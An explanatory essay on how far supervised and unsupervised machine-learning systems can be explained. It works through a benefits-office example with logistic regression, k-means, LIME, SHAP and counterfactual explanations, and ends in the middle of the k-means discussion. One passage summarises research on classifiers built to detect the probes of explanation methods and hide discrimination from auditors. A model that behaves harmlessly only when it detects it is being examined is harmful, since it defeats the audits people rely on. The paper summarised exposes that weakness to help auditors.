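# Supervised and unsupervised machine learning: how far each can be explained to the people who rely on it

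## What supervised and unsupervised systems learn from, and what there is to explain

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. A developer chooses a general formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm changes those numbers until the formula fits a body of data. Banks use the resulting systems to score loans, hospitals to read scans, and public agencies to decide which files an inspector should open first. Textbooks usually divide the field into supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, every example has a label, which is the answer somebody has attached to it, and the system learns to predict the label. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no labels, and the system learns groups, outliers or compact descriptions from the data.

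The division between supervised and unsupervised systems matters outside the field because many people believe that the outputs of a supervised system can be explained at least in part, and those of an unsupervised system hardly at all. If they were right, an agency that must give the public reasons for its decisions would have grounds to avoid unsupervised systems altogether.

A small example helps to keep the terms apart. A benefits office holds four claims and knows two facts about each.

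| Claim | Months on benefit | Savings (thousands of euros) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 1 |
| D | 20 | 3 |

Suppose inspectors have checked the files and found that B and D were overpaid and A and C were not. Those four verdicts are labels. A supervised algorithm given these labels will learn that savings separate the overpaid claims from the rest and that months on benefit do not. Without the labels, a clustering algorithm set to make two groups will put A with B and C with D, because in the numbers as they stand a gap of ten is larger than a gap of two. Both results describe the four rows correctly, but only the supervised one is related to overpayment.

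### What a system is corrected against

The training signal is whatever a system is corrected against while it learns. This correction is easy to picture when the data has labels. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2023), a guide from the education and research agency of the US federal courts, illustrates it with a cartoon face. Four digits encode the face: 1 for a round outline, 2 for each eye and 4 for the smile. A single artificial neuron adds the digits and reports a face if the total reaches 9. A one-eyed face, 1-0-2-4, totals 7, so the neuron does not report a face. But the picture is labelled as a face, so the training procedure changes the formula to add 2 to every total, and the one-eyed face now passes. Real training spreads such corrections over thousands or billions of numbers, but it uses the same process of guessing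 and checking.

Unsupervised algorithms also have a target, but nobody supplies it for each case. The standard clustering method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each case to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This process reduces the total squared distance between cases and their centres. Other unsupervised methods compress many columns of data into a few, or give each case an anomaly score, a number for how unusual it is.

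Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict one part of the data from another. A language model, for example, predicts the next word in a text, and training corrects it against the word that actually came next. Many writers count this as unsupervised learning because no person labelled the data. In *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different From Unsupervised?*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) distinguish self-supervised from unsupervised learning because a self-supervised method still creates a supervisory signal from its inputs.

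Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards, which are numbers that score how well its actions turned out. A program can improve at the board game Go this way, by playing it. Developers of chat systems commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning after self-supervised training on text.

People use the term "semi-supervised learning" inconsistently. IBM's advice to customers gives the usual definition, which is learning from a training set in which some examples have labels and others do not. Researchers who build anomaly detectors often mean something else. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) reviews systems that monitor footage for accidents, falls or crimes. Developers train many of these on normal footage only, and the detector raises an alarm when it reconstructs or predicts a new clip badly. Earlier papers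 often called such detectors unsupervised. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues call them semi-supervised instead, because somebody first had to separate the normal footage from the abnormal, which "implicitly introduces label information". They reserve "unsupervised" for methods that use unsorted footage and rely on anomalies being rare.

The same distinction would apply at the benefits office. If it trains a detector only on claims that inspectors have cleared, it has labelled every row "not overpaid", even though the file has no column for that label. A claimant can then ask who cleared those claims and by what standard, and someone can answer. If it trains on the whole archive, the question is whether most of the archived claims were sound.

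### Who holds that unsupervised systems are opaque

The belief is easiest to find in commercial advice. The IBM text calls the results of supervised learning "highly accurate and trustworthy" and criticizes unsupervised learning for "a lack of transparency into how data is clustered". That criticism is odd when applied to k-means, because the whole procedure can be stated in one sentence.

The belief is harder to identify clearly in legal writing, though the guide for federal judges comes close to stating it. In the guide, Baker and colleagues describe supervised learning as "one of the easier AI methodologies to understand", and they warn that an unsupervised search may turn up meaningless connections, such as two faces matched because the lighting was similar. They write that such a false match becomes hard or impossible to detect when it arises within a neural network, a model made of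 many layers of simple connected units. They define the "black box" as the part of the network between input and output, and they expect the difficulty to grow with the number of layers. But their own worked example of supervised learning is a neural network, so on their account the same system uses one of the easier methods to understand and contains a black box. *AI for Judges*, an earlier policy brief by the same three authors (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021), also traces many of the pending due-process issues to neural networks and to the black-box aspects of machine learning generally.

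*Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation* (Brkan and Bonnet, 2020), an article on the EU's data protection law, ties explainability to the words "supervised" and "unsupervised", but uses them to describe who operates a system, regardless of whether it learned from labels. A supervised agent is one that a trained operator directs, such as a military swarm of drones, and an unsupervised agent is one that an untrained member of the public uses, such as Apple's voice assistant Siri. Brkan and Bonnet expect explanation to be easier with a trained operator because the operator knows the equipment. Their article therefore doesn't support the common belief about supervised and unsupervised learning.

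Other texts draw no such distinction. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft by the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator) and the Alan Turing Institute, gives the same advice for supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, sees the opacity and nonintuitive correlations of artificial intelligence as a threat to the core values of American administrative law, and attributes both to artificial intelligence in general. Lawyers and regulators are worried about opacity, but these texts give little support to the idea that missing labels cause it.

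### Training signal and model form

People who hold the common belief confuse the training signal with the model form. The model form is the kind of function that training produces, which can be anything from a short list of weights to a network with billions of parameters. The two properties vary independently, as four familiar systems show.

| | Few parameters | Very many parameters |
|---|---|---|
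| Learned from labels | Logistic regression | Deep image classifier |
| Learned without labels from outside | k-means | Large language model |

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability. For the benefit claims the whole model is

p(overpaid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ × months + w₂ × savings)),

and training sets three numbers, b, w₁ and w₂. The k-means model of the same claims consists of two centres, at (10, 2) and (20, 2), so it has four numbers, and a new claim joins whichever centre is nearer. A clerk with a pocket calculator could work either model by hand.

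Nobody can follow a deep image classifier's computation from input to output. It may have learned from a million accurately labelled photographs, but the labels specify only its outputs, not what the layers in between compute. The same is true of a large language model, on a larger scale. K-means is far easier to follow than the image classifier, even though it learns without labels. But simple kinds of model can also be too large to follow, such as a logistic regression with a weight for each of 20,000 words, or k-means with hundreds of centres in a thousand dimensions. An interpretable model, one that a person can follow all the way through, has to be small as well as simple in kind.

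Labels affect how easily people can interpret a model's output. Logistic regression returns a probability of "overpaid", a word that the inspectors already use and have applied to real files. The k-means model returns "group 2", so someone has to look at the group's members, decide what they have in common, and defend that interpretation.

All four systems also differ from older software in that no person chose every step they follow. Brkan and Bonnet imagine a university that admits students by averaging their marks and ranking them, and then the same university using a neural network trained on school records. A person chose every step of the averaging rule and can say why. The computer works out the network's combination of variables and its thresholds, which no one wrote down. Any kind of learning, with or without labels, means losing a person who can explain every step.

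### Four questions and three audiences

Suppose now that the office's system has flagged claim D. A request to "explain the system" could mean any of four things:

- How did the developers train it? The answer concerns which years of files they used, who attached the labels if there were any, and what they left out.
- How does the model work? For logistic regression this is the formula with its three numbers filled in.
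- Why did it give this output for this claim? Here the answer might be that savings of 3,000 euros pushed the score over the threshold.
- What does the output mean? "Overpaid, 0.8" and "group 2" are both incomplete until somebody has said what they assert about the claimant.

Computer scientists call an account of the whole model a global explanation and an account of a single output a local one. Brkan and Bonnet also distinguish an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which describes why it was correct, though they concede that the border is blurred. Before either, people need to understand what the output means. In one of their examples, a university tells a rejected applicant that her chances of academic success are lower than those of other students. That is a reason of sorts, but the "chances" are themselves an output, so she still needs to know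 what went into them and might also ask what counted as success.

Knowing how a system works does not settle what its behaviour means either. Brkan and Bonnet give the example of two tortoise robots that the cybernetician William Grey Walter built in 1948. Each had light sensors and a small lamp that came on when no light was detected. It moved towards any light it detected and otherwise wandered. In front of a mirror, the robots approached the reflection of their own lamps, the lamps went off and on again, and the robots shook. Walter described them as dancing and recognising themselves, although nothing in the circuits he had built gave them either ability.

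People need different explanations depending on their role. An operator, such as the caseworker with the score on the screen, has to decide today whether to open the file. The person affected wants to know what the office holds against her and whether it is true. A reviewer, who may be a judge, an auditor or an appeals officer, comes later and needs enough of a record to decide whether the office acted properly. Brkan and Bonnet point out that an explanation in terms of code and weights may serve a trained operator well but hardly help an untrained claimant. The UK regulator, the ICO, reports in *What goes into an explanation?* that what people expect or find useful depends on the decision, the person, the type of data and the setting. Baker and colleagues list questions for judges that lean towards training and testing: what the system was built to identify, how it weighs its inputs, how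 often it raises false alarms or misses true cases, and who validated it. A claimant could get complete answers to these questions and still not know why her own claim was flagged.

### Adding the labels last

The sharpest challenge to a deep divide between the two kinds of learning comes from Allerbo and Schön. They start from the fact that many models compute a prediction as a weighted sum of the known outputs in the training data:

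prediction = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ.

Each y is a known output (a label, or a measurement such as a temperature), and each s is the weight given to one training case when predicting the output for the new case. If the weights depend only on the inputs, a developer can calculate them all before seeing any outputs.

Suppose a new benefit claim, E, arrives with 18 months and savings of 3,000 euros. The office predicts whether E is overpaid from the two most similar claims on file, C and D. Each gets a weight of ½, while A and B get 0. The office can set these weights without the inspectors' findings. It then multiplies each weight by the finding for that claim, 1 for overpaid and 0 for not. C contributes 0 and D contributes ½, so the prediction for E is ½. If the inspectors had also found C overpaid, the same weights would have given a prediction of 1.

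The hard part is choosing the settings, such as how many neighbours to use or how long to train. Practitioners normally try several settings and keep the one that best predicts labels held back from training. Allerbo and Schön instead choose settings that make predictions for new inputs vary about as much as the known outputs do. A model that smooths too much gives almost the same answer everywhere, and one that smooths too little swings wildly between the data points. They then replace the outputs with random numbers, so the criterion no longer depends on the real outputs. In its simplest version, the criterion is to bring the average of s₁² + … + sₙ² for new cases as close as possible to 1. Similarly, they train neural networks on random labels and add the true ones once the parameters are fixed.

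They also prove a bound for one simple model, linear regression with a penalty on large weights. When the numbers of cases and features grow in proportion, the expected error of their method stays below 2.45 times the lowest attainable, as long as the signal is between 1 and 80 times as strong as the noise. The guarantee does not hold when this ratio gets very low or very high.

The experiments used two sets of images and four sets of industrial or scientific measurements, with 500 training and 100 test cases drawn from each set ten times. Some of the median results follow. Results for images are the share of correct answers, where guessing gives 0.1. Results for measurements are R², where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

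| Data and model | Trained with the outputs | Outputs added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Handwritten digits, nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Handwritten digits, random forest | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Small photographs, neural network | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Superconductor temperatures, neural network | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Computer run times, random forest | 0.96 | 0.34 |

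Most pairs are close, and a few favour the version without outputs. Random forests do much worse without outputs, falling from 0.83 to 0.29, so Allerbo and Schön's abstract understates the gap when it lists random forests among the models that perform similarly. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which splits the cases by tests such as "savings above 2,000 euros". Allerbo and Schön attribute the gap to the role of the outputs in choosing the splits. In the table of four benefit claims, for example, nothing favours a split on savings over a split on months once the inspectors' verdicts are removed.

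The neural networks were also small, with one hidden layer, and were trained on only 500 cases because computing the weights takes so much computation. A network that recognises a third of small photographs is a poor stand-in for the deep image classifier in the grid. Moreover, in ordinary training the labels do shape the inside of a network, because the weights come to depend on them. Allerbo and Schön offer the method as evidence about how the two kinds of learning are related, and do not recommend leaving the outputs out in practice.

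When two networks are the same size, and one is trained with the true digit labels while the other is given them only at the end, the second is slightly less accurate but no harder to interpret. The absence of labels during training is therefore not what makes a network hard to interpret. Yet until the second network is given labels, it can only relate new images to old ones, and none of its outputs stands for a seven or a three. Finding out that the method worked also required labels on the 100 test images in each draw.

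## Explaining a prediction learned from labels

When a supervised system flags a benefit claim, its output comes with a label, such as "overpaid". Anyone explaining the flag must still say what the label records, identify the model's form, account for this particular output, and check that the account matches what the model computes. Labels make the first step possible but help little with the other three.

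### What the label records

Suppose the benefits office has trained a model on several thousand past claims, each labelled by whether a caseworker found an overpayment. A caseworker can miss an overpayment, so the label doesn't always show whether the claimant was overpaid, and a claim that nobody opened has no label. A score of 62% therefore estimates the chance that a caseworker who checks the claim will find an overpayment. If the office tells the claimant that she has probably been overpaid, it claims more than the model predicts.

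In other fields the gap is wider. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses models that courts use to judge the risk of reoffending, where the label is arrest within a few years of release. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) describes a hypothetical law school that wants to measure "admissibility". Nobody can observe it, so the school predicts law school grades instead.

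Rudin also warns against confusing how a model works with how the world works. If savings raise the score, caseworkers found more overpayments among past claimants with savings. The model would be the same whether those claimants failed to declare the money or caseworkers looked harder at their files.

### Models a person can follow

Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020), in *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning*, note that researchers increasingly keep the word "explainable" for models that people can understand only with outside help, such as a visualization. The office's logistic regression needs no such help. Its whole content is

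log-odds = −3 + 0.1 × months + 0.5 × savings,

with savings in thousands of euros. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%. Claim D has 20 months and savings of 3, so it scores −3 + 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, which converts to about 62%.

| Claim | Months | Savings | Log-odds | Probability |
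|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | −1.5 | 18% |
| B | 10 | 3 | −0.5 | 38% |
| C | 20 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| D | 20 | 3 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Average claim | 15 | 2 | −0.5 | 38% |

Babic and Cohen point out that even this model takes an ordinary reader considerable effort to understand, because its weights act on a logarithmic scale. Another thousand euros always adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which raises claim A from 18% to 27% and claim D from 62% to 73%, but would raise a claim already at 95% by less than two points. They conclude that interpretability is a matter of degree and that nobody has defined its boundary exactly.

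The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much a feature matters. If the office records savings in hundreds of euros, claim D has savings of 30 and training produces a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The product is still 1.5 and the prediction is still 62%.

Many supervised models lack this stability. The nearest-neighbour method compared claim E (18 months, 3,000 euros) with its two closest claims, C and D, and predicted ½. If savings are measured in hundreds of euros instead of thousands, the gap between E and C grows from 2 to 20, and the two closest claims become D and B. The inspectors found both overpaid, so the prediction becomes 1. Support vector machines that compare cases by distance have the same problem. Neural networks usually end up with different predictions because the scale of the inputs affects each step of training. Even logistic regression's predictions change if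 the developer penalizes large weights, since a weight of 0.05 is penalized less than one of 0.5. Decision trees are unaffected, because a split at 2 thousand euros becomes a split at 20 hundred. For the other models, developers usually rescale all columns to a common range first, and an explanation of the model should mention this.

A scorecard is an even simpler interpretable model that gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. Rudin reprints one for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Four of its five items add a point each, including two or more prior arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24. The fifth subtracts a point for release at 40 or later. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, 2 means 73.1% and 3 means 88.1%. Logistic regression gives the same probabilities if the log-odds equal the score minus 1, so the scorecard is a logistic regression with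 whole-number weights. Rudin warns that rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to reduce accuracy. The algorithm behind this scorecard instead searches directly for the best whole numbers.

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements. Rudin's example comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which learned it from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
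- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can see, without an expert's help, that this list uses the age and sex of a 19-year-old man with a clean record to predict that he will be arrested. A judge may find that unacceptable.

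CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least λ, so at λ = 0.01 a rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, although CORELS solved this case in under a minute. Older tree-building methods add one condition at a time and can produce trees too large to interpret. Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do equally well.

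Additive models allow more flexibility. They replace each weight with a curve:

log-odds = b + f₁(months) + f₂(savings).

In an additive model, a caseworker could read the effect of savings from a graph, which might rise steeply up to 2,000 euros and then level off. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, shown as contour maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps from common methods are too irregular for practitioners to interpret or check against what they know. Koike instead restricts every map to a simple parametric surface that is bell-shaped but not necessarily symmetrical. On six benchmarks, this method was nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted maps. A developer who chooses an additive model therefore still has to keep its curves and maps simple.

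### Dividing one output among the features

Now the office has to say why claim D got 62%. An attribution divides the output among the features, and it needs something to compare the claim with. The usual choice is the average claim, with 15 months and savings of 2. For a formula like the office's, each feature contributes its weight times its distance from the average:

- Months: 0.1 × (20 − 15) = 0.5
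- Savings: 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5

Together they make up the whole difference of 1.0 between D's score of 0.5 and the average claim's −0.5.

Claims B and C also score −0.5, so each differs from D by 1.0. But B has the same savings as D, so the entire difference between them comes from months, while the difference between C and D comes entirely from savings. All three attributions are correct. A letter that attributes half of the score to savings is incomplete unless it states which comparison was used.

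When the model is too complex for this sum, developers often use LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It approximates the complex model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. For claim D, the program invents many variations on D, runs the complex model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variations close to D. Babic and Cohen set out the calculation, which chooses the h that minimizes

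L(f, h, π) + Ω(h).

Here f is the complex model, h is a candidate explanation, and π measures how close each variation is to the case. L is the total squared disagreement between f and h, weighted by π, and Ω is a penalty for the complexity of h, such as the number of features it uses. Babic and Cohen stress that mathematics does not determine any of these choices. A developer who widens the neighbourhood can get a different explanation for the same claim.

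SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the winnings of a team among its players. In SHAP the players are features, and the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

- n is the number of features.
- S is a group of features that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
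- v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have this claim's values and the other features vary as they do in the data.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in output when feature i also takes this claim's value.
- The fraction with factorials is a weight. If the features are filled in one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly those in S come before i.

With two features there are only two groups to consider for months, the empty group and savings alone, and each gets a weight of ½. The average output is −0.5. Filling in only D's months gives 0, as does filling in only D's savings, and filling in both gives 0.5. So the contribution of months is

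½ × [0 − (−0.5)] + ½ × [0.5 − 0] = 0.5,

which matches the simpler sum. With 20 features there are more than half a million groups to consider for each one, so programs estimate the result or use shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model.

SHAP contributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, but they can hide how features work together. Suppose a new model adds an extra 1.0 to the log-odds when a claimant has both more than 18 months on benefit and more than 2,500 euros in savings. Claim D now scores 1.5. If missing values are filled in from the average claim, months add 0.5 when filled in first and 1.5 when filled in second, and the same is true of savings. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each feature 1.0. A model with no extra rule and twice the weight on each feature would give the claimant the same two numbers, so she could not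 tell from them that the extra 1.0 depended on having both.

### Explaining by what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the prediction. Rudin's example is a bank that tells an applicant she would have qualified for a loan if she had $1,000 less debt. If the office flags every claim above 50%, claim D's log-odds would have to fall by 0.5 to reach the threshold. Either 1,000 euros less in savings or five fewer months on benefit would lower them by that much.

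Anybody with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the changed values, which makes it easier to verify than an attribution. The difficulty is deciding which change is "smallest". Suppose that changing savings by €1,000 or the number of months by 5 would each alter the prediction. If savings are measured in thousands of euros, the change in savings is smaller (1 against 5), but if they are measured in hundreds, the change in months is smaller (5 against 10). The explanation therefore depends on the units, even though the prediction does not, unless somebody decides how many euros count as much as a month.

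Neither answer gives the claimant much to act on. She can't shorten the time she has already spent on benefit. Spending 1,000 euros might remove the flag from a future claim, but would not change whether the office overpaid her on this one. Rudin adds that a decision often involves facts outside the database, which an explanation based on the smallest change leaves out. Babic and Cohen object more broadly to explanations added after training, because several can fit the same output and none has to include the actual reasons for it.

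### Testing an explanation against the model

Rudin's main objection to LIME and similar methods is that their approximations of a complex model must be wrong in some cases. If an approximation always matched the model, she argues, the model would be unnecessary. And if it matches 90% of the time, the person affected cannot tell whether her case is in the other 10%.

Two models can make the same predictions from different features, so matching a model's outputs isn't enough to explain it either. Rudin cites ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use for bail and parole. The journalists built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use race only indirectly, through features that correlate with it. The ProPublica model described a pattern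 in the scores, and she would prefer to call such results "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

Her argument is strongest against an explanation meant to stand in for the whole model. An explanation can also be partial and still true. The counterfactual for claim D and the two contributions of 0.5 are exactly right about the model. The harder problem is telling whether an explanation of a deep network is partial or false.

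Research from 2018 to 2024 found several ways in which such explanations go wrong. Many explanations of image classifiers are saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter most to the output. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer. This erased what the networks had learned, but some methods still produced much the same maps, because they mostly picked out edges in the picture. Other methods passed this test, including simple ones based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. If a method gives similar maps for networks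 trained on true and shuffled labels, its maps cannot explain what a network learned from the labels.

A developer can also deceive the explanation method. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial cases, which often look unlike real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that detected the artificial cases. The classifiers discriminated by race or sex on real cases but behaved harmlessly on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked harmless. Auditors who rely on LIME to examine a supplier's secret model are exposed to this trick, unlike those who can read a scorecard.

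Even without deception, the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that popular methods often picked different features as the most important for the same prediction, and that practitioners had no agreed way to choose between them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions from a family of methods that includes SHAP may be no better than guessing at whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. This holds when the model can take sufficiently varied forms, as neural networks can, because an attribution compares the case with a baseline. If claim D's savings make a positive contribution, that reflects a comparison of 3,000 euros with the average, and in a sufficiently flexible model the score could still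 fall at 3,100 euros. This can't happen in the office's logistic regression, because the weight on savings is the same for every claim.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) asked how much of a model can be rebuilt from its explanations. They turned each method's output into one curve per feature, added up the curves without further fitting, and compared the result with the model's predictions on new cases. They tested SHAP, LIME and two methods that produce curves directly. One, the partial dependence plot, sets a feature to a given value in every case and averages the model's outputs. The other, accumulated local effects, does something similar within narrow ranges of the feature, to avoid combinations of features that never occur.

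The models were random forests, boosted trees, small neural networks and support vector machines. Across 13 real datasets, the share of the variation in their predictions that each method recovered was:

| Method | Original explanation | Curve values shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 |

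A negative value means the rebuilt model did worse than always predicting the average. The explanations therefore carried information about these models. LIME did badly partly because its curves were too flat, and rescaling them raised its score to 0.76.

The study also accounts for some of the disagreement between methods. Selbæk and Hammer prove that partial dependence gives the best possible additive summary when features are independent of one another. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on artificial data with independent features, as the theorem implies, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features were related. Two methods can therefore disagree about a claim without either being wrong, because they treat related features differently.

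These results are compatible with the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concern what a method can guarantee for any model in a broad class. Selbæk and Hammer measured averages over whole datasets, after smoothing the attributions for many cases into curves, so a score of 0.80 is only weak evidence that the explanation of claim D is right. Selbæk and Hammer also left out one dataset on which partial dependence failed so badly for a single model that the failure dominated the averages.

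Their most practical findings concern the measures that researchers use to score explanations. They damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether six measures gave the originals better scores. Three measures, including their own, did so at least 95% of the time. A fourth, called infidelity, usually gave a shuffled explanation a better score than the original. The remaining two give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, and they scored the damaged version as better about two times in three. An office that buys explanation software based on such scores could choose the worse product.

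It can protect itself by first running the software on a model whose correct explanation it already knows. For claim D and the logistic regression, the answer should be 0.5 from months and 0.5 from savings. Selbæk and Hammer found that the standard LIME program stores its weights for numerical predictions twice, once with the signs reversed, and that the more obvious place to look holds the reversed copy. They caught the error during development, and their code now includes a test of this kind.

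### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

Complex models would not need explaining if interpretable ones could replace them without predicting less well. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes the common view that performance comes with complexity, which reduces interpretability, but adds that a more complex model isn't necessarily more accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least as a general rule. She says there is often no significant difference in performance when the data is in tables with meaningful columns. Her three-rule list predicted arrests in Broward County about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This comparison is weak evidence against the trade-off, however. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is too complicated.

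She also argues that interpretable models can become more accurate during a project. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved accuracy more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and starting again. A long questionnaire also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one error.

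Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested the trade-off on two public policy problems. In one, a school predicts which students will fail so that it can offer them tutoring. In the other, a county predicts which houses would sell for at least $645,000 so that tax assessors can inspect them. The researchers assumed that the school could tutor only a quarter of the students and the assessors could visit only a quarter of the houses, so they measured overall accuracy and also precision among the top quarter, which is the share of those flagged cases that were correct.

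| Problem and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Students, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Houses, overall accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Houses, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The models had nearly the same overall accuracy. But for every thousand houses the assessors visited, using the black box would lead them to about 70 more that belonged on the list, and that difference is what matters to an agency with few inspectors. The student result is less reliable, because two columns included absences and failures from the year that the models were supposed to predict. Bell and colleagues consider this harmless because it made the task easier for every model, but an easier task can also hide differences between models. They also surveyed people who work in the two fields, and found that the black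 boxes were no harder for them to understand than the other models.

Newer comparisons on tabular data mostly find that interpretable models are only slightly less accurate than black boxes. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, black boxes averaged an area under the curve of 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. This measure is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study by Johansson and colleagues of 16 drug research tasks, in which large combinations of models were only slightly more accurate than interpretable ones. Zschech and colleagues, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compare five kinds of additive model with six conventional methods and report no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

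Selbæk and Hammer think their results count against Rudin's argument. The model rebuilt from SHAP scored 0.895, almost as high as the additive model, so an office could keep the black box's accuracy and lose little in explanation. But they attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features, which additive explanations cannot convey. So where the black box beats the additive model, it does so largely because of interactions that the explanation leaves out. They also acknowledge that their score doesn't measure whether a person can contest a decision.

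There is a theoretical case for complexity too. Agarwal proves, within a formal framework for simple classifiers, that for every simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both more accurate and fairer. The theorem doesn't show that the improvement is large, or that an office with a few thousand files could find the better classifier.

With images, it is harder to make a model interpretable without losing accuracy. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains there, but maintains that developers can build some interpretability into such networks without making them less accurate. Babic and Cohen say that in medicine and elsewhere the most accurate system sometimes cannot be interpretable. They would rather have lawmakers choose between accuracy and interpretability than accept explanations that may not give the real reasons. One of Rudin's proposals would require any organization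 that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. At the benefits office, the figure to compare is how many overpayments each model would find among the claims that caseworkers have time to check.

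## Explaining a group or an alarm found without labels

Without the inspectors' verdicts, the benefits office cannot train a model to predict overpayments. It can still sort its claims into groups of similar cases, or look for claims that are unlike the rest. The caseworker then receives "group 2" or "unusual, 0.58", and has to explain a result that nobody has yet connected to overpayment. With the simplest methods she can do the whole calculation by hand, but it is harder to defend the choices that developers made before it began.

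### How k-means arrives at its groups

The k-means algorithm tries to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = sum over all claims of [(months − centre's months)² + (savings − centre's savings)²],

where "centre" means the centre nearest to the claim. Suppose the office asks for two groups, records savings in thousands of euros, and starts with centres at claims A and C. B is nearer to A and D is nearer to C, so the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}. The centres move to the group averages, (10, 2) and (20, 2). Every claim is still nearest to its own centre, so the algorithm stops at a cost of 4.

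If the algorithm starts with centres at A and B, it reaches a different result. C joins A, because its squared distance is 100 to A and 104 to B, and D joins B. The centres move to (15, 1) and (15, 3), no claim changes group, and the algorithm stops with a total squared distance of 100. Developers therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest total, but they usually still can't be sure it is the best possible. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* that finding the best grouping is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly.

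Besides the starting points, people make four other choices that can change the groups:

- **Features.** If the office leaves out savings, A and B become identical, and so do C and D.
- **Distance.** A related method, k-medians, adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, so a single claimant with 200 months on benefit pulls the centre less.
- **Number of groups.** The lowest possible cost is 4 with two groups, 2 with three and 0 with four. An extra group never raises it, so the cost alone cannot tell the office how many groups to ask for.
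- **Units.** Recording savings in hundreds of euros multiplies every gap in savings by ten and leaves the gaps in months alone.

The choice of units is enough to reverse the result:

| How the office records the data | Cost of {A, B} and {C, D} | Cost of {A, C} and {B, D} |
|---|---|---|
| Savings in thousands | 4 | 100 |
| Savings in hundreds | 400 | 100 |
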